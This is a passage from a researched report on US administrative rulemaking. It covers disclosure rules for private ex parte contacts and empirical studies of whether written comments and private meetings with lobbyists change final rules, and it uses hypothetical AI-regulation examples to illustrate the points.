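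None of this advice is binding. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2014) states that agencies decide for themselves whether to follow ACUS's advice. A later bulletin, ACUS's *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking* (2025), repeats the advice for each stage and confirms that the law does not require agencies to disclose contacts that occur before they propose a rule.

### Should the early stage stay private?

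ACUS favors leaving the pre-proposal stage open because early conversations help an agency gather essential information, write a better proposal and build agreement. It also says that some people will share sensitive information only in private, and considers early contacts less likely to cause harm. Siciliano asked ACUS to replace "few if any" restrictions with "no" restrictions. The policy dates back to at least 1995, when the Clinton administration told agencies to remove rules that limited contact before a proposal, except those that only required disclosure of a meeting's time, place, purpose and participants.

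In *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (2018), the Surface Transportation Board argued that early contacts might do less harm because any information it relied on from an early meeting would be evident in the proposal, and the public could then respond to it.

The argument works for facts, as long as the agency can still change its mind when the public hears them. But the agency may already have made much of its decision by then. *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (Nou and Stiglitz, 2016) calls the pre-proposal stage one of the most critical, because the choice of options to consider can shape everything that follows. It cites a study of 42 rules that took more than four years, on average, to reach the proposal stage. If an official considers three safety tests and drops one after a developer's call, the proposal may discuss only the other two, and the public would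 have to notice that one was missing.

Outsiders may not know that an agency is writing a rule. Agencies are supposed to list their coming rules twice a year in the public Unified Agenda. Using data from 1983 to 2014, Nou and Stiglitz found that about 70% of proposed rules had not appeared there before they were published. A developer might learn of an unlisted rule when an official calls with a technical question, but a safety group that hasn't heard of the rule cannot ask for a meeting about it.

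Wagner's work on information capture supports two objections that are in tension with each other. The first is that early access is extremely unequal. Murphy reports that Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants, issued between 1994 and 2009. Before proposing a rule, the agency had an average of 178 contacts with interested parties. About 170 were with regulated companies, nine with states and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Murphy cautions that the study covered one agency and one kind of rule, and that officials who need to understand an industrial process naturally call the firms that use it. The figures also don't measure how much difference each contact made. But public-interest groups were largely absent from the stage at which agencies may make most of their decisions.

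The second objection is to disclosure itself. Wagner argues that several legal reforms meant to make agency decisions more transparent have inadvertently given participants an incentive to overwhelm the system. If the EPA had to file a long summary of each of those 170 contacts, a company might hold extra meetings to put more of its arguments on file.

Murphy proposes prompt, electronic and searchable disclosure of early contacts. The idea came from John Walke, a clean air lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, when Murphy asked him which single change would help him most. Short, searchable entries would partly address Wagner's second objection, since a group could look up one company or one test without reading everything. They would also show outsiders that a rule was under way. It is unclear whether officials and companies would then behave differently. But ACUS argues for leaving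 the early stage open mostly because it opposes restricting conversations, and a one-line record of a meeting would restrict them very little.

### Three working systems

Agencies may adopt stricter procedures than the APA requires, and some have. As Sferra-Bonistalli described them in 2013, the FCC's rules sorted proceedings by whether private contact was unrestricted, allowed if outsiders disclosed it, or prohibited. Ordinary rulemaking fell into the second category, which lawyers call "permit-but-disclose". The FCC introduced this system in 1987, ten years after *Home Box Office*, and updated it in 1997. A company could still visit a commissioner about a proposed rule, but its rivals and critics could find out what it had said and file a reply.

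In 1977 the Surface Transportation Board's predecessor banned private contacts during rulemaking, calling them "just as improper" there as in any other proceeding. The Board began to waive the ban in 2015. In one case, about the performance data that railroads must report, its staff met companies and customers and filed summaries of the meetings. According to the Federal Register notice, the Board revised its proposal significantly in response to the meetings and written comments, and believed that the final rule was better as a result. This is evidence that meetings can be useful to officials even when they are openly recorded. It is weaker evidence that the rule improved, because the Board was judging its own work.

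In 2018 the Board replaced the ban with a system that permits contacts and requires disclosure after a proposal. Under the terms it had proposed, a company would submit a summary within two business days of a meeting, and the Board would post it within seven days of receiving a complete version. A company with confidential material would file both a public and a confidential summary.

The Surface Transportation Board did not disclose private contacts that took place before it proposed a rule, and several groups objected. The Association of American Railroads and the Western Coal Traffic League, which often want opposite things from the Board, both wanted disclosure to start earlier, when the Board first asks for views on a possible rule. The League argued that people would be less willing to write detailed early comments if the Board might reject those comments because of private conversations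 the writers could not rebut. The Board replied that it had received 25 comments in a recent case that began with informal meetings. But people might have written more, or different, comments if they had known what others had said. A grain and feed association suggested that the Board list in each proposal everyone it had consulted, as it had done in that case.

Some lawyers think even the new system is too strict. Law360's *Transpo Board Should Broaden Ex Parte Rules Further* urges the Board to loosen it and notes that the Department of Transportation has cancelled a policy that discouraged contacts after a proposal. In 2022 the department issued guidance that encouraged such contacts.

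The White House has a separate system for OIRA, the office that reviews major agency rules. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 required OIRA to keep a public log of its conversations with outsiders about rules under review, including the date, participants and subject. OIRA also had to invite the agency that wrote the rule to any such meeting and pass on written material it received from outsiders. Because OIRA reviews many rules before agencies publish them as proposals, its log can include contacts from a stage when an agency may keep its own contacts private. If a developer meets an agency in March and OIRA in April about the same unpublished rule, the public may be able to find a record of only the April meeting.

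The order does not require a full account of what people said, and outsiders can make their case without a meeting. The watchdog group POGO criticised later guidance on OIRA's disclosures for covering only formal face-to-face meetings. Its *Greater Transparency Needed for Regulatory Review Meetings* argues that the requirements should also cover other communications, such as phone calls and voicemails, and that the guidance had no means of enforcement.

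These systems are easier to undo than a statute would be. The FCC and the Board can amend their rules through notice and comment, and a president can revoke an executive order without Congress's approval. Under *Vermont Yankee*, courts would have little power to restore the duties.

### Which AI rules do these duties reach?

These duties all apply to the executive branch, and most begin when an agency publishes a proposed regulation, but much of the drafting of AI rules happens elsewhere.

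The APA's disclosure rules do not apply to the drafting of statutes because the APA does not treat Congress as an agency. A senator's aide can go through a bill line by line with a developer's lawyer, and there is no docket in which to record the discussion. Recommendation 2014-4 also does not address the special issues raised by contacts between agencies and members of Congress. If a developer persuades a senator to call an agency about a testing rule, an agency policy modelled on the recommendation might not cover the call.

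Contacts about technical standards escape disclosure for a different reason. The committee members who write standards are usually not federal officials, so a developer's employee who proposes wording to them is not contacting an agency. If an agency later proposes to make the standard compulsory, it should record meetings about that proposal. But by then the committee will have finished the text, and the agency's docket need not show which company asked for which clause.

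A voluntary agreement involves no proposed rule, so there is no date on which disclosure has to start. Officials could negotiate safety commitments with five developers for months and publish only the final agreement. The Freedom of Information Act offers some help, since anyone can request federal agency records not covered by its nine exemptions. However, requesters have to describe the records they want, and if nobody documented a phone call, there is no record of it to release.

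The EU's Code of Practice is outside US law, and the EU has its own rules on publishing meetings. If a US agency wrote a similar code as non-binding guidance, Recommendation 2014-4 would not apply, even if the agency invited public comments. An agency could therefore issue much the same safety test either as a regulation, with a record of its later meetings, or as guidance, without one.

| Form of AI rule | Ban on private contacts, 5 U.S.C. 557(d) | Disclosure of meetings after a proposal | OIRA's public log |
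|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | No | No | No |
| Agency regulation | Only if the agency must use trial-like procedures | Yes, mostly under the agency's own policy | Yes, if OIRA reviews the rule |
| Code of practice | No | Only if an agency proposes it as a regulation | Only if OIRA reviews it |
| Technical standard | No | Only if an agency proposes to adopt it in a regulation, and only for contacts with the agency | Only if OIRA reviews that regulation |
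| Voluntary agreement | No | No | No |

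## Whose written comments change final rules?

Written comments are the best-documented form of lobbying in US rulemaking. The docket holds the proposal, the comments and the final rule, so a researcher can check whether the text changed the way a commenter asked. Several studies have found that businesses get more of what they ask for than other commenters do, and that money and expertise help. But the newest research finds that agencies also change a great deal that no comment seems to have discussed.

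### How researchers measure influence

Suppose an agency proposes requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 3 days. A developer asks for 15 days in a written comment, and the final rule allows 15. Researchers have four main ways to record what happened.

One method is to have people read the documents. For Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying coalitions, research assistants compared each proposal and final rule with what each commenter had requested. They gave a score of 2 if the agency met most of the requests and −2 if the rule clearly moved in the opposite direction. The developer in the example would score 2. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, scored −2 after it opposed a 2018 proposal from the bureau that regulates offshore drilling.

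Software can look for copied text instead. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) counted the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Phrases that long rarely match by chance. One of the highest counts was for a comment from Occupy the SEC, an advocacy group that wanted limits on banks' investments to cover their top employees' investments too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, changed the rule exactly as the group suggested.

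Researchers can also count how often an agency cites comments in the preamble, the introduction to a final rule where the agency responds to comments. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) did this for comments from members of Congress on rules the SEC proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC cited committee chairs and members of the majority party no more often than their colleagues, but it cited better comments more often.

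The newest approach splits a proposed rule into single obligations. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey breaks each obligation, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment", into an actor, a word like "must" or "may", an action and an object. Software then looks for the same obligation in the final rule.

Each method can show at most that the final rule matched what a commenter wanted. The agency might have chosen 15 days even without the developer's comment. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that a comment and a final rule may share a phrase because the commenter and the agency both copied it from somewhere else.

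### Businesses and everyone else

Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) found that businesses took part more than other groups, but it found little sign that they had more influence over the result. Tran and colleagues write that early studies in general found little business advantage, and that later researchers had much more data.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reached a different conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the content of final rules, and their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

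Commenters' influence is hard to compare because they ask for different things. A trucking company might ask for six more months to comply, while a safety group asks the agency to start again with a stricter rule. If officials grant modest requests and refuse ambitious ones, regardless of who makes them, the company will look more influential. A correlation between business requests and rule changes therefore can't show whether officials favour businesses or just modest requests.

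Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined prominent rules, which more people watch. It covered 12 regulations with economic effects of at least $100 million each, issued by seven agencies. Commenters raised 708 separate issues, and the agencies made changes on 42% of them. The rate depended heavily on the kind of request.

| What the comment did | How often the agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Asked for clearer wording | 54% |
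| Asked for a change of substance | 38% |
| Made an economic argument | 29% |
| Made a legal argument | 14% |

Agencies turned down 65% of requests for a stricter rule and 59% of requests for a looser one, which is a small gap compared with the differences in the table. They were no more likely to agree when several commenters raised the same issue.

Shapiro's method gives every issue equal weight, so a clarified definition counts as much as a dropped requirement. An agency could grant many small requests, refuse the few that mattered, and still appear responsive. Shapiro suggests that agencies may do this deliberately, looking for concessions that leave the rule's main provisions unchanged.

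### Form letters and coalitions

Advocacy groups sometimes ask thousands of supporters to send an agency the same letter. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) summarises research by Steven Balla and co-authors on 21 rules the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. They compared 720 letter campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves.

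The EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' own comments. But it referred to an organisation's comment 14 times on average, and to a campaign's letters only three times. The researchers also checked five features of each rule, including who had to comply, by when, and what they had to monitor. Changes to these features matched the requested ones 42% of the time for the organisations' comments and 26% of the time for the campaigns.

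Campaigns mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, so the gap might reflect what people requested as much as how they requested it. Judge-Lord's more basic objection is that comparing form letters with technical comments treats them as competing when they may be part of the same effort. For example, the Sierra Club's lawyers may send a long technical comment while its digital team organises form letters to give that comment political weight.

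Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions that wanted the same outcome. He drew a random sample of 31 rules with a letter campaign and added 45 rules without a campaign on which the same organisations had commented. His team coded 6,171 documents from 256 coalitions, though 102 of these had only one member. He found little evidence that campaigns directly improved a coalition's chances of getting the outcome it wanted.

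Organisations' comments did worse than average on rules with a campaign, scoring −0.75 on the scale from −2 to 2, against zero for the whole sample. This doesn't show that campaigns backfire, because, as Judge-Lord suggests, groups may decide whether to mobilise the public based on how likely they think they are to win. If they campaign only when they expect to lose, even a helpful campaign could look useless.

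Coalitions did better when they had more members of Congress on their side, although legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. Public pressure might still influence rules indirectly, through Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed the "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing, thousands of people wrote in support. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" members of Congress whom the industry had relied on to kill the rule.

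This does not necessarily conflict with Kinnard's finding that powerful members of Congress get no special treatment from the SEC. Kinnard compared individual members at one agency by counting citations, while Judge-Lord counted the legislators in each coalition and checked whether the rule changed. An agency could pay no extra attention to a committee chair and still change a rule when twenty legislators press for it together.

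The number of comments is also a poor guide to the number of independent voices. The average EPA campaign brought in 10,487 letters, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, though the median was only 408. The variety of commenters may matter more than the number of comments. Dwidar's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, found that agencies changed rules more in response to coalitions that included different kinds of organisation. But according to Carpenter and colleagues, only some diverse coalitions seem to have this influence, including those with more resources.

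### Money, lawyers and copied text

Most studies compare businesses with other groups, which leaves open whether rich businesses do better than poor ones. Carpenter and colleagues collected all 264,709 public comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened US financial regulation. They linked 52,672 of these to 5,869 organisations whose wealth or political spending they could look up.

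The inequality starts with who submits comments. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of non-profits outside banking. The non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, roughly eleven times the average for those that did not.

Among banks and listed companies that commented, wealthier ones got more of their wording into the final documents. The pattern was less clear for non-profits, and those with more volunteers did no better. Expertise seems to explain much of the wealthier commenters' advantage. Each additional legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words of copied text, and ten more technical terms with about one more word. Campaign donations and spending on lobbyists explained little of the advantage, although Carpenter and colleagues warn that both might still matter at earlier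 stages.

This fits Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbyists mostly provide free work. The highest-scoring comment came from a law firm acting for the US Chamber of Commerce, Verizon and others. It included a marked-up copy of the SEC's proposed rule on whistleblowers, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. A small charity could have had the same objections but been unable to supply replacement wording.

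There are two reasons to treat the copied words with caution. First, long comments contain both more technical terms and more phrases to copy, so length alone could produce some of the link between technical terms and copying. Second, the count covers the preamble as well as the rule, so a bank's score goes up even if the SEC quotes its argument in order to reject it. Yet leaving out the preamble would hide some real victories, because a deletion adds no new words to the rule, only to the explanation in the preamble. For example, the credit rating company Standard & Poor's asked the SEC to drop a requirement to track whether certain debts had been paid off, and the SEC did.

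The choice of measure can change the finding. Carpenter and colleagues describe two earlier studies of comments on SEC rules. Ban and You (2019) found that the SEC was more likely to cite organisations that spent more on lobbying. Rashin (2020) looked for policy changes and found no link between them and an organisation's resources.

### Cited, then rejected

Both findings could be right if agencies often cite well-resourced groups without doing what they ask. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and distinguished between an agency mentioning a comment and changing the rule's binding text, a distinction lost in citation counts.

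Tran and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the citations came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping the policy they wanted. A company that can afford to sue gets a careful reply, but not necessarily the change it wants. Shapiro found a similar pattern, with legal arguments drawing the longest responses and the fewest changes.

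An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. In its final rule on AI incident reports, an agency cites a developer's comment 30 times and changes the text on 6 of those points. It cites a safety group's comment 8 times and changes the text on 4.

| Measure | Developer | Safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 30 | 8 |
| Changes to the text | 6 | 4 |
| Changes per citation | 20% | 50% |

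The developer has almost four times the influence of the safety group when influence is measured by citations. Its lead is much smaller when measured by changes to the text, and a smaller share of its cited points succeeded. None of these figures measures how much each change mattered.

Love's result is a strong reason to distrust studies that count citations alone, but weaker evidence that comments are futile. A third of citations did come with a change, and commenters sometimes want no change. If the safety group asks the agency to keep the 3-day deadline, and the agency cites its comment when keeping it, the group has gotten what it asked for.

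### Changes that no comment discussed

Love traced what became of comments, whereas Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, started from the rules. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022 and used a language model, GPT-5, to help extract every obligation from the proposed and final texts. They then used the model to classify which of 70,075 comments discussed which obligations. Fan and Yao checked samples of both steps without seeing the model's answers, and their own answers mostly matched.

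They found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of the 36 rulemakings. Comments discussed only 684 of them (5.6%), yet the EPA revised about 6,300, slightly more than half of the full set. Even if it had revised all 684 that drew a comment, some 5,650 of the revised obligations (89%) would have drawn no comment.

The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters discussed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But that comparison pools all the rulemakings, and pooling can create a gap even when comments have no effect. In this invented example, an agency writes one contentious rule and one uncontroversial rule, each with 100 obligations.

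| Rule | Revised, among heavily discussed obligations | Revised, among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Contentious rule | 32 of 40 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Quiet rule | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both together | 34 of 50 (68%) | 66 of 150 (44%) |

Within each rule, the agency treats discussed and undiscussed obligations alike. The gap of 24 percentage points between them appears only because the contentious rule attracted more comments and also changed more, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the comments.

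When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the heavily discussed ones had 1.54 times the odds of being revised. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a large one.

Opposition made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one commenter supported, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that officials simply count the comments for and against a clause. It is weaker evidence of which commenters got what they wanted, because Fan and Yao count an obligation as revised whether the EPA made it stricter, weaker or just clearer, and some obligations had both supporters and opponents.

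One of Fan and Yao's findings seems to contradict the usual worry about business influence. Among heavily discussed obligations, organisations wrote most of the comments on 13 of the 15 that the EPA only reworded, but on 57 of the 100 that it changed in substance. This finding deserves little weight because it rests on just 15 reworded obligations, and Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. When they used a stricter method of guessing, organisations wrote most of the comments on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few for a comparison.

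The larger problem is that Fan and Yao couldn't read many of the comments. In their full EPA collection, 57% of comments consisted only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit long technical arguments. They recovered the text of 1,634 attachments, but only about a third of the comments in their 36 rulemakings were usable. A trade association's 60-page attachment could discuss dozens of obligations that appear in their data to have drawn no comment. They also did not measure how many relevant comments their matching process missed.

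The main point would probably hold even if the discussed obligations were heavily undercounted. If the true number were five times as high, at 3,420, and the EPA had revised 69% of them, about 63% of all the revised obligations would still have drawn no comment.

### How much of a proposal survives?

Leahey covered many more agencies. He compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions, using documents from 2016 to 2026, and found that 32% of proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and 2,050 remained in modified form. The final rules also contained some 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposal, which nobody could have commented on directly. Agencies changed a "must" to a "may", or the reverse, in fewer than 1% of the surviving obligations.

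Survival rates ranged from 57% at the Treasury to 19% at the Interior Department. Leahey suggests that some agencies may revise more before they publish a proposal. If so, a high survival rate could mean that the important arguments took place earlier.

Fan and Yao's figures look very different, with the EPA dropping only 1.6% of obligations outright. The two studies cover different rules and also define survival differently. Leahey's software compares the grammatical parts of a sentence. If "the developer must report incidents within 3 days" in a proposal becomes "incident reports are due within 3 days" in the final rule, the software may record one deleted obligation and one new one. Leahey acknowledges that the software can miscount reworded obligations this way.

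Fan and Yao used software that compared whole sentences for similarity, which handles rewording better. But because many sentences in rules resemble each other, it could treat different requirements as the same. For example, it might match a deleted duty to test for cyberattack risks with a surviving duty to test for biological risks. When Fan and Yao checked how well the software distinguished wording edits from changes of substance, its classifications matched those of human readers only slightly more often than chance would predict.

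A small technical choice can change these numbers a lot. When Fan and Yao required both versions of an obligation to appear in the same numbered section, the share counted as modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, because the EPA often renumbers provisions. The two studies show that agencies rewrite much of a rule after proposing it, but their survival rates depend too much on method to be quoted as facts about how rules change.

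Leahey treats his result as evidence that notice and comment works as a filter that removes many obligations and edits few. But his data contain no comments. They show that many obligations disappear between the proposal and the final rule, a period when much besides commenting happens.

### Why the results clash

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Suppose a developer comments on a rule with 200 obligations and asks for ten changes, but gets only a longer deadline. A study that scores comments would rate this one mostly unsuccessful, and a study that counts revised obligations would record one out of 200. The developer might reasonably consider the comment a great success, because the longer deadline saves it more money than the other nine changes would have saved together.

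Researchers also study very different rules. At ACUS's *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, a speaker said that the median proposed rule draws about 12 comments and that the most common number is zero. Yackee and Yackee's sample had roughly 50 comments per rule, while Fan and Yao's had almost 2,000. A few companies may be the only commenters on a rule that gets little attention, but their opponents also comment on prominent rules, and officials know that journalists and legislators are watching. Business could therefore have an advantage on ordinary rules that disappears in a sample of contentious ones.

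The results also vary by period. Fan and Yao found signs that the link between comments and revisions was strongest for rules proposed between 2010 and 2015 and weakest for rules finalised under the Trump administration. Judge-Lord found more successful public-interest campaigns in the Obama years and more successful business campaigns in the Trump years. The results of a study that covers one presidency may partly reflect which groups that administration agreed with.

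The hardest problem is that agencies anticipate objections. An official who expects opposition to a 3-day deadline can prepare for it in different ways, and researchers who rely on the public record will misread most of them.

| What happened | Deadline she first wanted | Proposal | Final rule | Change that researchers see | Change the developer caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment persuades her | 3 days | 3 days | 15 days | 12 days | 12 days |
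| She asks for more than she wants, so that she can give way later | 15 days | 3 days | 15 days | 12 days | 0 |
| A phone call persuades her before she publishes the proposal | 3 days | 15 days | 15 days | 0 | 12 days |

Shapiro raises the possibility in the middle row, which he calls over-proposing and which would make comments look more powerful than they are. The scenario in the last row has the opposite effect, and studies of comments cannot detect it because they start from the proposal. Yackee (2011) complained that the vast majority of rulemaking studies ignore how agencies develop their proposals.

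Anticipation also affects who comments. A developer that got its 15 days before the proposal was published has little to complain about and may not comment. In Fan and Yao's sample, 59.5% of comments expressed opposition and 25.8% support, as one would expect if satisfied people tend to stay quiet. The most influential company might then be missing from the data, or appear only through a short letter of support.

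### What could explain the undiscussed changes?

If comments did not prompt most of the EPA's revisions, private lobbying may have prompted some of them. Fan and Yao list meetings, White House review and lobbying before a proposal among the channels their data do not cover.

A rule can also change for many innocent reasons. Agency engineers find mistakes in their own drafts. Lawyers bring the wording into line with a new court decision. Officials may reconsider a technical point or simplify the rule to meet a statutory deadline.

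Comments can also change obligations that they never mention. Suppose the AI incident rule applies to "frontier models", and fifty commenters object to the definition of that term. The agency narrows the definition and then has to adjust thirty obligations that use it. Those obligations would appear to have changed without any comment, although the comments on the definition caused every change. Fan and Yao's method is vulnerable to this error because it excludes provisions that only define terms. In a rule on AI, the definition of the covered models could matter more than any single obligation.

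*What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) examined comments on high-stakes financial rules. According to Fan and Yao, it found that most comments simply gave information and that few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Companies may rarely make such threats, or they may make them in private, and the content of written comments doesn't settle which.

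Suppose the EPA softened a monitoring duty that no comment had discussed. An engineer might have found that the required instrument didn't work, the White House might have objected to the cost, or a company might have phoned the agency. In each case, Fan and Yao's data would contain the same proposed and final versions of the duty and no matching comment. If the company called after the proposal came out, EPA staff should have put a summary of the call in the docket, but Fan and Yao analysed only the comments.

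## Do private meetings change rules more than written comments?

Researchers can download written comments, but phone calls made before a rule is proposed usually leave no public record. To study private contact, researchers have had to interview lobbyists or find the few agencies that kept logs. They have mostly found that people who talk to officials privately get what they want more often than people who only write, but it is much harder to tell whether the conversations are the reason.

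### Asking the lobbyists

Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* studied 19 rules that seven US transport agencies finished or withdrew between 2002 and 2005, on subjects such as school bus safety and bridge inspections. Each rule began with an advance notice, in which an agency outlines how it might regulate and asks for views before it writes a proposal. Yackee took her list of people to phone from these early comments, assuming that anyone who lobbied privately would also comment to keep the option of going to court.

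Her team sampled 230 of the 619 comments, and 133 of the commenters agreed to an interview. The interviewers asked them whether they had communicated with transport officials about the rule apart from their comment. Of the 126 who answered, 49 said they had, usually face to face. Of those 49, 25 thought the contact had a moderate to large effect on the rule.

Yackee's coders then compared each advance notice with what the agency published next, either a proposal or a notice of withdrawal. They scored the change as +1 if it expanded the government's role, −1 if it reduced that role and 0 otherwise. They scored what each commenter wanted on the same scale and counted a match when the two scores agreed. If an agency's advance notice suggested a mandatory safety test for AI models and its proposal left the test out, the change would score −1. Every commenter who wanted less regulation would then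 get a match, including those who never spoke to an official.

Of the 133 commenters, 68 wanted less regulation and got it, and 23 wanted more and got it, for a total of 91 matches. Using the advance notice as the starting point helps to explain the imbalance. An advance notice can suggest requirements that the agency later drops, and each rule that lost requirements this way scored −1. Withdrawing a plan to regulate also scored −1, and the agencies withdrew seven of the 19 rules. A single decision produced a match for every commenter who wanted it, so the 68 matches don't represent 68 separate decisions.

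Yackee estimated that commenters had an 82% chance of a match if they had private contact and a 58% chance if they did not, holding constant whether Congress had required the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the proposal. The link remained after further controls for lobbying through Congress or the courts, the rule's complexity, and whether people thought their written comments had worked.

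Private contact was associated with a rise from 64% to 82% for rules that the agencies finished, and from 43% to 84% for rules they withdrew. Yackee calls this difference only suggestive, since the estimate for withdrawn rules is based on 41 people and seven rules. But if private lobbying is especially good at stopping rules, studies that compare comments with final rules will miss its biggest successes.

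Everyone in the sample had submitted written comments, so the gap of 24 percentage points is the advantage of people who also talked privately with officials over people who only commented. The gap could arise even if no conversation changed anything. Suppose 67 of 100 commenters want what the agency has already decided to do, and officials talk privately to 32 of those 67 and to 7 of the other 33. Then 32 of the 39 people who talked to officials (82%) get what they want, compared with 35 of the 61 who didn't (57%).

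| | Wanted what the agency had already decided | Wanted something else | Share who got their wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact and a comment | 32 | 7 | 82% |
| Comment only | 35 | 26 | 57% |

These invented numbers almost reproduce Yackee's result. They assume only that officials talk to people they already agree with roughly twice as often as to others. Hall and Deardorff similarly expect lobbyists in Congress to concentrate on their allies.

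The lobbyists' ratings of their own influence also complicate the picture. Businesses made up only 31% of those with private contacts and rated the influence of their contacts lowest, at an average of 1.8 on a scale that ran up to 5. Public-interest groups, unions, academics and other private participants averaged 2.1, and government bodies, mostly state transport departments, averaged 2.8. This doesn't look much like capture by industry. But a lobbyist whose side won may credit her phone call afterwards, and a company may prefer to play down its influence.

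Some evidence supports the idea that private contact works by giving officials facts and free labour. People with private contacts were 52% more likely than other commenters to give officials data or studies, and 62% more likely to give them draft wording. Yackee could not tell whether they provided this material in private or in their comments.

The sample is unusual too. Between 1995 and 2006, US agencies began about 650 rules with an advance notice and issued more than 6,100 final rules through notice and comment. An agency may publish an advance notice because it wants outsiders' help, which would make it unusually easy to influence. Or the notice may bring in so much written information that private conversations matter less than usual. Yackee raises both possibilities but cannot tell from her data which is right.

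### Who gets in before the proposal

A fairly even mix of people contacted the transport agencies, but regulated companies accounted for nearly all contacts with the EPA before it proposed its air-toxics rules. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that about half of the industry's contacts, 86 per rule, were written exchanges that began with a formal EPA request for information. The other 84 per rule were informal meetings, calls and letters.

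Even counting only these informal contacts, industry had about 120 for each one by a public-interest group. Wagner and colleagues give the ratio as 170, which does not fit their own averages. In written comments, the ratio was about 15 to 1. Private access was therefore far more unequal than commenting, even though the agency had a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and other traditional forms of capture.

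Wagner and colleagues could not measure the effect of the early contacts, because companies were talking to the EPA well before it wrote a first draft and nobody could say what the EPA would otherwise have proposed. But they quote a company official who spent about nine months turning the firm's own design standards into a 300-page draft regulation, and delivered it before the EPA had really started work. The official believed the draft had "a tremendous impact".

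Public-interest groups seem to have focused on lawsuits instead. Courts had set deadlines for 66 of the 90 rules, probably after environmental groups sued the EPA for being late. Wagner and colleagues suspect these lawsuits may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends even more on the companies that hold the data.

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski interviewed dozens of officials for *Democratizing Rule Development* and found that many agencies try to involve the public before they publish a proposal. But the efforts were mostly unsystematic, and many relied on people to volunteer, which does little to reach groups that don't usually take part.

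Meetings are better documented in financial regulation, because several agencies chose to publish records of theirs while writing rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec counted meetings at five agencies about the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit and from investing in hedge funds. Her count covers the period from July 2010, when the Act became law, to October 2011, when the agencies proposed the rule.

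| Who met the agencies | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 |
| Law firms representing the industry | 35 |
| The industry's trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 |
| Public-interest, labour and research groups | 19 |
| Paul Volcker, two senators who backed the rule, and their staff | 12 |

The industry and its representatives had about 93% of the meetings. JPMorgan Chase had 27, more than all the public-interest, labour and research groups together. The count includes some duplication, because the law firms usually brought their clients. The imbalance extended beyond this rule. Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks’ three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) reports that Goldman Sachs attended 222 meetings over three years of work on Dodd-Frank, while the most active reform group attended 43.

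Meetings with lobbyists don't always persuade regulators. Bart Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates commodity trading, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists’ efforts to shape it* that he would politely hear the lobbyists out, but didn't think the meetings were very valuable because Congress had told the commission to go in a different direction. A regulator has an obvious reason to say this in public, but we can't conclude from the number of meetings that he was wrong.

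### What investors thought the meetings were worth

Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, used share prices to estimate the value of private meetings. He used the Federal Reserve's logs to find which listed companies had met its officials before it proposed a Dodd-Frank rule. He then established when each proposal became public and tracked share prices minute by minute. If investors expect a rule to cost a bank $2 billion and the published version will cost it only $1.5 billion, the bank's shares should rise almost at once. This method uses investors' expectations in place of the early draft, which researchers usually lack.

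Companies often wanted a rule to treat them differently from their competitors. Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to regulate "debit card networks" and to define the term. Visa and Mastercard wanted the definition to include newer rivals. The Federal Reserve decided that American Express, PayPal and LevelUp did not run debit card networks, so its price limits did not apply to them.

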